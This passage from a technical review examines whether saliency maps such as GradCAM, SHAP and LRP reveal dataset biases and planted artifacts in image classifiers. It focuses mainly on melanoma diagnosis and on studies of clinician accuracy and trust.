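| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the biased network. With a warning, only the people who saw TCAV scores did, giving it a median rating of 2. The SmoothGrad maps may still have had some effect, since people who saw them gave the biased network a median rating one point lower than the sound one, with or without a warning. People who saw only predictions did not rate the biased network lower. The maps seem to have made people less confident in the network without convincing them that it was defective.

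Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, and we can't tell from a rating of 3 whether a person had spotted the artifact. The participants were also judging dog breeds, so the study is only weak evidence of how dermatologists would use a saliency map of a mole.

### Information that people may not see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the similarity scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. They constructed two sets of maps for a simple task with a planted stripe. The ideal maps marked the stripe when a biased network would use it and the object otherwise, while the random maps were pure noise. On the unknown-artifact measure, where lower is meant to be better, the ideal maps scored 0.991 and the random maps 0.996. On the known-artifact measure, the random maps scored 0.965, close to the ideal maps' 1.000.

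The strength of the noise may explain why these results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that SSIM is near zero for unrelated noise. The unrelated patches in the earlier SSIM example had a variance of 0.04. With a variance of 0.000002, they would score 0.996, almost the same as two blank patches.

Cardozo and colleagues replaced the similarity score with a classifier that predicts from one saliency map whether the map came from a biased or a sound network. For each planted artifact, they trained 100 biased and 100 sound networks. They trained the classifier on maps from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on maps from the other 30 of each. An accuracy of 50 percent would mean that the maps gave the classifier no useful information.

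In theory, the classifier's lowest possible average loss, measured in bits, is:

minimum loss = 1 − D(biased maps, sound maps)

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if biased and sound networks produce the same distribution of maps and 1 if the two distributions don't overlap. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead because a real classifier often doesn't reach the minimum loss and its loss is hard to estimate.

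One study used integrated gradients to explain networks that recognized simple synthetic shapes. On dSprites, a set of flat shapes, the classifier was 72 percent accurate for noise added to the whole image, 80 percent for a small square and 83 percent for a stripe. On 3dshapes, a set of solid objects, accuracy was 99 to 100 percent for all three.

The maps contained some information even when the image had no artifact and belonged to another class. For such images, accuracy was 59 to 69 percent on dSprites and at least 98 percent on 3dshapes. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these maps that a person could use, though they didn't test this with human readers.

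This is good evidence that a bias can leave traces in saliency maps that people may miss. But the researchers trained the classifier on maps from 140 networks that they already knew to be biased or sound, and they trained it separately for each artifact. A developer who has one melanoma classifier and doesn't suspect an artifact has no such examples. Both studies can therefore be right, because the maps may contain information that people fail to find.

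Security researchers have used similar classifiers to find trojans, which are triggers that an attacker plants in a network to make it give a chosen answer. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an AUC of up to 0.99 for telling tampered networks from clean ones, but those networks detected malicious PDF files and did not classify images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) criticizes the usual practice of inspecting maps one image at a time, because it assumes that a person can see the shortcut. For example, networks can predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray without using anything obvious to a human reader. The paper proposes checking maps quantitatively across a dataset.

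### Three biases in tissue slides

The most favorable results come from Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2020), in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*. They trained GoogLeNet, an early Inception network, to find cancer in small patches of microscope images of stained tissue, then used LRP to explain its predictions and tested three kinds of bias.

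They planted only one of these as an artifact. In every cancer image, they replaced a 5 by 5 pixel square in the top left corner with a color close to that of the stain, so the square was sometimes hardly visible. It covered 25 of the image's 40,000 pixels. The network reached 100 percent test accuracy, and its maps highlighted the square.

In another experiment, the bias came from labeling 2,116 breast tissue images by only the cell at the center of each one. The network's maps concentrated on the center, and the network sometimes missed cancer elsewhere. When Hägele and colleagues reduced the bias by training on randomly positioned crops, the maps spread out and the AUC improved by about 5 percent.

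In one experiment, researchers left dead tissue (necrosis) out of the melanoma training images to create a sampling bias. The network then mistook large areas of necrosis for cancer, and the saliency maps showed where. This is an exception to the idea that maps can't reveal missing training data, because they can help when the missing feature occupies a clear area of a test image.

Hägele and colleagues claim that such maps can expose biases from a single affected image. But they knew each bias before they looked, and didn't test whether people without that knowledge could find it. They included GradCAM only to show that its maps were coarser than LRP's. A GradCAM map might have highlighted the top left corner, but could not have outlined a square 5 pixels wide.

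### GradCAM and SHAP on bird photographs

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) tested GradCAM and a form of SHAP, along with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME. They also dealt with a weakness in many tests with planted artifacts. If a network can still predict the label from the original image, it may use the image, the artifact, or both.

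The researchers first randomized the labels, keeping each one with probability r and flipping it otherwise. A network that ignored the artifact could therefore expect an accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). With r = 0.5, the original photograph contained no information about the new label. They then planted an artifact in one class, so any network with high accuracy had to rely on it.

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) described an earlier benchmark and found that some methods were more likely than others to highlight irrelevant features. Zhou and colleagues object that the networks in this benchmark could have ignored an object that was supposed to matter, because the background alone gave the answer. The benchmark in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) avoids this problem by placing geometric shapes on busy pictures and testing the networks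 on different backgrounds. The networks were about 99 percent accurate, so they had presumably learned the shapes. But a network could recognize a triangle from one corner, while the benchmark's ideal map marks the whole triangle.

Zhou and colleagues used photographs of easily confused bird species and planted a blur, a brightness change, a color shift, pixel noise or a watermark. They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks with completely shuffled labels, and 70 percent of these reached more than 95 percent accuracy. For these networks, they measured the share of each map that fell in the region R where the artifact could appear:

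share = Σ |sᵢ| over the pixels in R / Σ |sᵢ| over all pixels

Here sᵢ is the importance of pixel i. They included the same region for images without the artifact, because the artifact's absence was also evidence for a class. The share should be close to 100 percent, but no method reached this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69 percent when the region covered 40 percent of the image. A random map would have scored about 40 percent, so SHAP found some of the evidence. However, it placed nearly a third of the importance on pixels that could not have helped the classifier.

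The maps often showed a watermark's influence better when it was present than when it was absent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network responds to the watermark when it is there and otherwise gives a default answer. Methods that hide parts of an image can easily remove a watermark but can't easily add one. The same problem could arise with the colored patches in the ISIC archive. A network that treats a patch as a sign of a benign lesion may classify another lesion as malignant partly because it has no patch, and the map would have nothing obvious to highlight.

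They also checked whether the maps tracked the network's reliance on the artifact. As a network's accuracy rose during training, SHAP assigned steadily more importance to watermarks, but the trend for other methods and artifacts was weak or noisy. SHAP also worked better on larger watermarks, which is unfortunate because developers need the most help with artifacts they can't easily see.

In another experiment, they left some information in the original photographs by varying r. Suppose r = 0.7 and the network is perfect with the artifact. Its accuracy is at most 0.7 with only the original features, and 0.5 with no features. Using accuracy instead of a class score, the artifact's Shapley value is at least:

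½ [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.7)] = 0.40

The total attribution to divide is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the artifact should receive at least 80 percent of it. As r rose, SHAP's maps showed the expected decrease for watermarks but not for the other artifacts.

| Study | Images | GradCAM | SHAP | Human readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues | Hands, knees and dogs | No | No | 200 people |
| Cardozo and colleagues | Simple shapes | No | No | None |
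| Hägele and colleagues | Tissue slides | Only to compare resolution | No | None |
| Zhou and colleagues | Birds | Yes | Yes | None |

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) tested whether saliency maps of 100 images highlighted a planted patch that triggers a trojan. Only occlusion, which covers one area of the image at a time, consistently beat an edge detector. Shapley value sampling, which estimates the same kind of values as Kernel SHAP, was only modestly better than the edge detector on average. In *MISA* (2021), an example GradCAM map missed the main part of the trigger, and tampered images were harder to detect with such coarse maps than with DeepSHAP, a faster relative of Kernel SHAP for neural networks.

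Some failures would remain even with exact Shapley values. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, for a broad class of methods, a value of zero doesn't generally mean that the model ignores the feature. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a lesion with a dark corner a score of 0.40. The score is 0.60 with only the lesion visible, 0.30 with only the corner visible, and 0.10 with both hidden. The corner raises the score by 0.20 when the lesion is hidden and lowers it by 0.20 when the lesion is visible, so its Shapley value is zero. Yet covering the corner in the photograph would raise the score from 0.40 to 0.60.

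### Planted artifacts in skin images

Researchers have also planted artifacts in skin images, but there appears to be no published test of whether GradCAM or Kernel SHAP finds them. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) put a small colored patch in a corner of each image and tied its color to the diagnosis during training. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes adding noise or squares to ISIC images. Both papers aim to train networks that ignore the artifact, and neither tests whether the maps find it.

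Such a test could borrow its design from *ICON decomposition*. The researchers inserted a microscope-like artifact into varying shares of one class of the ISIC 2019 images, then measured how much the networks relied on it. They also used a timestamp that appeared in no training image. The networks could not have learned a shortcut from the timestamp, so a method that detects one has produced a false positive.

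Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which developers test their saliency method on networks that must rely on a known feature before using it on the real network. For Young and colleagues' classifiers, this would mean shuffling the labels of photographs without dark corners, adding realistic dark corners to one class and training the same Inception network on the result. Developers could also train a control network on the true diagnoses, with dark corners added equally often to both classes. If GradCAM or Kernel SHAP highlighted the corners as strongly for the control network as for the first, a highlighted corner would be poor evidence of bias.

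*CAMEO* shows why this control matters. GradCAM++, a variant of GradCAM, consistently highlighted a ruler in the upper right corner of HAM10000 images. The researchers attributed this to the method's response to sharp edges and set the map to zero across the top 30 percent and right 40 percent of the image. They needed to remove the ruler because they used the maps to make new training images. But the classifier may have relied on the ruler, since rulers are more common beside melanomas in some ISIC data. Erasing that part of the map would hide this reliance, along with any effect of a dark corner in the same place.

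## Comparisons with dermatologists

Without planted artifacts, researchers don't know what a saliency map should highlight, so several groups have compared maps with what dermatologists look for. This tests whether a map makes medical sense, but a map can make medical sense without being faithful to the classifier, or be faithful without making medical sense.

Eigen-CAM, a relative of GradCAM, can produce a map that looks medically sensible but is wrong about the model. It uses the same feature maps as GradCAM but not the class score, and it maps the combination of filters that accounts for as much of the responses as possible. Suppose one filter responds to the lesion with a value of 5 in one cell, and another responds to a dark corner with a value of 1 in a different cell. Eigen-CAM highlights only the lesion, because the lesion filter accounts for most of the responses. But if the classification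 layer's weights for nevus are 0 for the lesion filter and 2 for the corner filter, the nevus score depends entirely on the corner. A dermatologist would probably approve of the Eigen-CAM map, although it highlights nothing that the nevus score depends on. GradCAM's nevus map would correctly highlight only the corner, even though that makes no medical sense.

### Five methods and three signs of melanoma

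*Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* (Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues, 2023) compared Eigen-CAM, GradCAM and three other methods with standard signs of melanoma. The study used 100 dermoscopic images that its network had correctly classified as melanoma. Two dermatologists who co-authored the paper graded each lesion from 0 to 2 for asymmetry, border irregularity and variety of color.

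They then graded each map for asymmetry, by how much its four quarters differed, and for border, by how much of the lesion's border it highlighted. Equal grades for lesion and map counted as total agreement, a difference of one as partial agreement and a difference of two as no agreement. They couldn't grade color this way because every heat map has many colors, so they imagined a map of the lesion's main color abnormalities and judged how well the real map matched it.

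The table gives the percentages of total, partial and no agreement. Score-CAM weights each feature map by how much the class score rises when only the area the map highlights is visible.

| Method | Asymmetry | Border | Color | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 52.5 / 41.5 / 6.0 | 32.6 / 57.9 / 9.5 | 34.5 / 61.5 / 4.0 | 40.0 / 53.6 / 6.4 |
| GradCAM++ | 50.5 / 46.5 / 3.0 | 38.9 / 41.1 / 20.0 | 20.5 / 66.0 / 13.5 | 36.6 / 51.4 / 12.0 |
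| LIME | 57.5 / 40.0 / 2.5 | 34.7 / 48.4 / 16.8 | 14.5 / 74.0 / 11.5 | 35.6 / 54.2 / 10.2 |
| Eigen-CAM | 26.0 / 48.0 / 26.0 | 32.6 / 54.7 / 12.6 | 37.5 / 60.5 / 2.0 | 32.0 / 54.4 / 13.6 |
| Score-CAM | 38.0 / 50.0 / 12.0 | 36.8 / 42.1 / 21.1 | 16.0 / 70.5 / 13.5 | 30.2 / 54.4 / 15.4 |

(The paper prints 6.84 percent for LIME's border disagreements, but its count of 32 out of 190 is 16.8 percent.)

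Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues add total and partial agreement, which gives GradCAM 93.6 percent. This is a generous measure. If the lesion and map grades were both random, with each grade equally likely, 33 percent would agree totally and 44 percent partially, for a combined 78 percent. A map that always got a grade of 1 for asymmetry and border would always agree at least partially with the lesion's grade. For border, all five methods had between 33 and 39 percent total agreement, which is close to what random grades would give, although the exact chance level depends on how often the dermatologists used each grade.

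The asymmetry score also ignores position, so a map that is uneven on the left counts as matching a lesion that is uneven on the right. Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues suspect a similar problem with LIME. Its patchwork maps are almost never symmetric, and most melanomas are asymmetric too, so the two match whatever part of the image the model used.

Eigen-CAM ignores the diagnosis, yet it had the most total agreement with the dermatologists on color, slightly more than GradCAM. The paper describes color as probably the most relevant of the three signs. (Its text names GradCAM as the best on color, with 40 percent, but that is GradCAM's figure for all three signs together.) Eigen-CAM often drew a rectangle over the whole lesion, which covered the color abnormalities wherever they were. The dermatologists noticed this and ranked it fourth and fifth of the five methods, with GradCAM and GradCAM++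 in the top two places.

Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues warn about confirmation bias, the tendency to disregard information that conflicts with one's beliefs. They write that the dermatologists assessed photographs and GradCAM maps separately and blindly to avoid this bias. But according to the methods section, the dermatologists viewed each map alongside its photograph and were blind only to the method's name. Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues also acknowledge that they couldn't measure whether a method and a dermatologist relied on the same features.

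The study also provides little evidence about dataset bias. A separate network first isolated the lesion and removed most of the background, including most of any dark corners or rulers. The classifier was right about all 100 images, so we can't tell how the maps would have looked when it was wrong.

### Overlap with marked features

*On the overlap between Grad-CAM saliency maps and explainable visual features* (Nunnari, Kadir and Sonntag, 2021) avoided this kind of confirmation bias by using marks that dermatologists had drawn without seeing the maps. The marks came from the 2018 ISIC competition and show five features that can indicate melanoma, such as streaks and pigment network. Of the 2,386 photographs, 1,963 contained at least one of these features.

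They turned each GradCAM map into a black-and-white mask by keeping everything above a threshold. They then compared this mask A with the marked area B using the Jaccard index:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index for a saliency map and dermatologists' marks is the area that both cover divided by the area that at least one covers. At the best threshold, the average index was 0.132 for a VGG16 network and 0.136 for a ResNet50. The best system in the competition, which had trained on such marks, scored 0.307.

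The paper gives no simple comparison for these averages, so they are hard to judge. If the marked features cover 6 percent of a photograph and lie inside a lesion that covers 40 percent, a map that highlights exactly the lesion would score 6/40, or 0.15. GradCAM may therefore be finding little more than the lesion.

Nunnari and colleagues then separated correct from incorrect classifications:

| Average overlap | VGG16, correct | VGG16, wrong | ResNet50, correct | ResNet50, wrong |
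|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas | 0.135 | 0.086 | 0.114 | 0.132 |
| Nevi | 0.134 | 0.143 | 0.144 | 0.127 |

For VGG16, the overlap was clearly lower on misclassified melanomas, and they suggest that this could help doctors spot mistakes. We calculate from their test statistic that a correctly classified melanoma had more overlap than a misclassified one in about 65 percent of pairs. Low overlap would therefore have an AUC of about 0.65 as a warning sign, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

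With ResNet50, the melanomas showed the opposite pattern, though the difference was not significant. The test statistic is larger than the paper's counts allow, so that result may contain an error. Nunnari and colleagues attribute the contrast to VGG16's finer grid, but the networks also differ in other ways, including accuracy.

Their example of a warning sign is a classifier that predicts melanoma while its saliency map misses the features a doctor would mark. But that prediction is wrong only when the lesion isn't melanoma, and VGG16's maps overlapped slightly more with doctors' markings on misclassified nevi than on correctly classified ones. The overlap was lower for missed melanomas, where GradCAM was showing the evidence for the wrong diagnosis.

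Low overlap might be more useful when the classifier labels a lesion benign. The doctor then wants to distinguish missed melanomas, whose overlap averaged 0.086, from correctly classified nevi, whose overlap averaged 0.134. But the standard deviation for those nevi was 0.147, larger than their average, so many of them probably had almost no overlap. A cutoff low enough to flag few nevi would miss most of the melanomas, and a higher one would flag many nevi. The doctor would also have to mark the features first, and a doctor who found streaks in a lesion would already have a reason to doubt a benign result.

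### A classifier trained on dermatologists' reasons

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a classifier that bases its diagnoses on the kinds of reasons dermatologists give. Fourteen dermatologists received 3,611 images from HAM10000, each labelled with the diagnosis. They explained each diagnosis by choosing characteristics such as "grey patterns" from a fixed list and marking where they saw them in the image. A ResNet50 learned to predict these characteristics, and it classifies a lesion as melanoma if it predicts at least two that indicate melanoma.

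The network's explanations are also GradCAM maps, but its training pushed them towards the dermatologists' marks. It minimized:

total loss = L_C + 10 × L_A

L_C is the error in predicting the characteristics. L_A gets smaller as the GradCAM map overlaps more with the marked region.

Chanda and colleagues compared these maps with GradCAM maps from an ordinary ResNet50 trained only on diagnoses. The networks had similar balanced accuracy, 81 and 80 percent. The maps' overlap with regions that clinicians marked was measured by Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. It was 0.48 for the new network and 0.39 for the ordinary one. A Dice score of 0.48 corresponds to a Jaccard index of roughly 0.32. The new network's maps were 35.9 times as bright inside the lesion as outside it, compared with 4.1 times for the ordinary network.

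This last result doesn't justify Chanda and colleagues' conclusion that the ordinary network learned false associations more often. The new network's training rewarded maps that matched marks on the lesion, so a brighter lesion in its maps shows that the training worked on the maps. It doesn't show how much either network's diagnosis would change if somebody added ink or a dark corner. They do illustrate robustness to artifacts in a supplementary figure, but their main argument relies on the maps.

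### Accuracy, confidence and trust

Chanda and colleagues then tested the system with 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists. Each clinician diagnosed about 15 photographs three times, at least two weeks apart. They had no help the first time, the classifier's diagnosis the second time, and both the diagnosis and an explanation the third time. The explanation named the characteristics the network had found and outlined where it had found them. The researchers used outlines because the dermatologists they consulted complained that heat maps hid the lesion.

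| | No help | Diagnosis | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the classifier | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the classifier was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The classifier's diagnosis clearly improved the clinicians' accuracy. Adding the explanation improved it by less than one further percentage point, which was not significant, but raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12 percent and their trust in the classifier by 18 percent.

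Agreement with wrong predictions rose by 4.8 points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −1.2 to 10.9, so the true effect could be zero or a serious increase. The estimate is imprecise because a clinician who saw 14 different lesions would have seen only about three wrong predictions.

The explanations also indicated whether the evidence for a characteristic was strong or weak. This should have helped clinicians decide when to be skeptical, but their average trust was 6.95 out of 10 when the classifier was certain and 6.96 when it wasn't.

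The phase with explanations always came last, so practice could account for some of the change. The study also had no phase with an ordinary heat map, and its design can't separate the effects of the outlines and the text, so it is only indirect evidence about GradCAM maps like those of Young and colleagues.

Chanda and colleagues give a good reason why ordinary maps could be worse. Suppose a map highlights the lower left of a lesion. The dermatologist looks there, finds a suspicious structure and assumes the model used it, although the map shows only the location. If the same area contains a ruler mark, the model may have used that instead. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, the team accepts this bias in reading maps when a developer is debugging a model but not when a doctor is making a diagnosis. That seems too lenient about debugging, because a developer who expects the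 model to use the lesion can just as easily accept a map that covers it and stop looking for dataset bias.

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested an improved classifier on 76 dermatologists and tracked their eye movements. They showed only the explanation in which the classifier was most confident. The dermatologists again always saw the diagnosis alone first and the explanation second. This time, balanced accuracy rose significantly, from 79.9 percent with the diagnosis alone to 82.7 percent with the explanation. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

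The dermatologists' eyes stopped at more points in a photograph when they disagreed with the classifier. Without explanations, the average was 19.6 points when they disagreed and 14.2 when they agreed. With explanations, the averages were 22.7 and 16.7. For photographs that the classifier got wrong, Chanda and colleagues found no significant difference between the phases with and without explanations, apparently in the number of these stops. The eye-tracking is therefore not evidence that explanations made the dermatologists more alert to errors.

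### When the model is wrong

Doctors can follow wrong suggestions even without a saliency map. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced readers and from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced ones. To protect patients from a biased classifier, a saliency map would have to counteract this tendency.

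There is little evidence that explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Only six explicitly tested for this effect. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Trust or confidence rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly.

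The larger experiments in the review give little evidence that heat maps help physicians. In a study of 92 radiologists, heat maps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions, though the researchers had designed those maps by hand. An eye-tracking study found that physicians looked at saliency maps no more when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe. Among 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, accuracy was 82.5 percent without help, 87.7 percent with a prediction, and 88.5 percent with both a prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The last increase was not significant, and when the explanations changed a decision, they made it worse 31 percent of the time. When 45 emergency physicians used GradCAM maps with real patients, they didn't change their diagnoses.

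Clinicians don't always like saliency maps. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons rated saliency maps the least satisfactory type of explanation. One complained that the map showed which part of the image the system was using but not whether the system was confident.

These studies mostly concern ordinary errors rather than a known dataset bias. Dermatologists might find it easier to reject a map that highlights a ruler far from the lesion than one that highlights the wrong part of a tumor. Neither of Chanda and colleagues' studies tested this. Researchers could test it by training a melanoma classifier on images with planted dark corners, then showing dermatologists its wrong predictions, half with maps and half without.

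Both studies that found a safety benefit used explanations designed to make clinicians compare alternatives. One showed similar past cases, and the other presented evidence for and against a diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues think the comparison helps because it makes clinicians weigh the alternatives instead of just looking at a highlighted area. The studies were small, with 16 and 10 clinicians. A melanoma tool could try the second approach by showing GradCAM maps for both melanoma and nevus.
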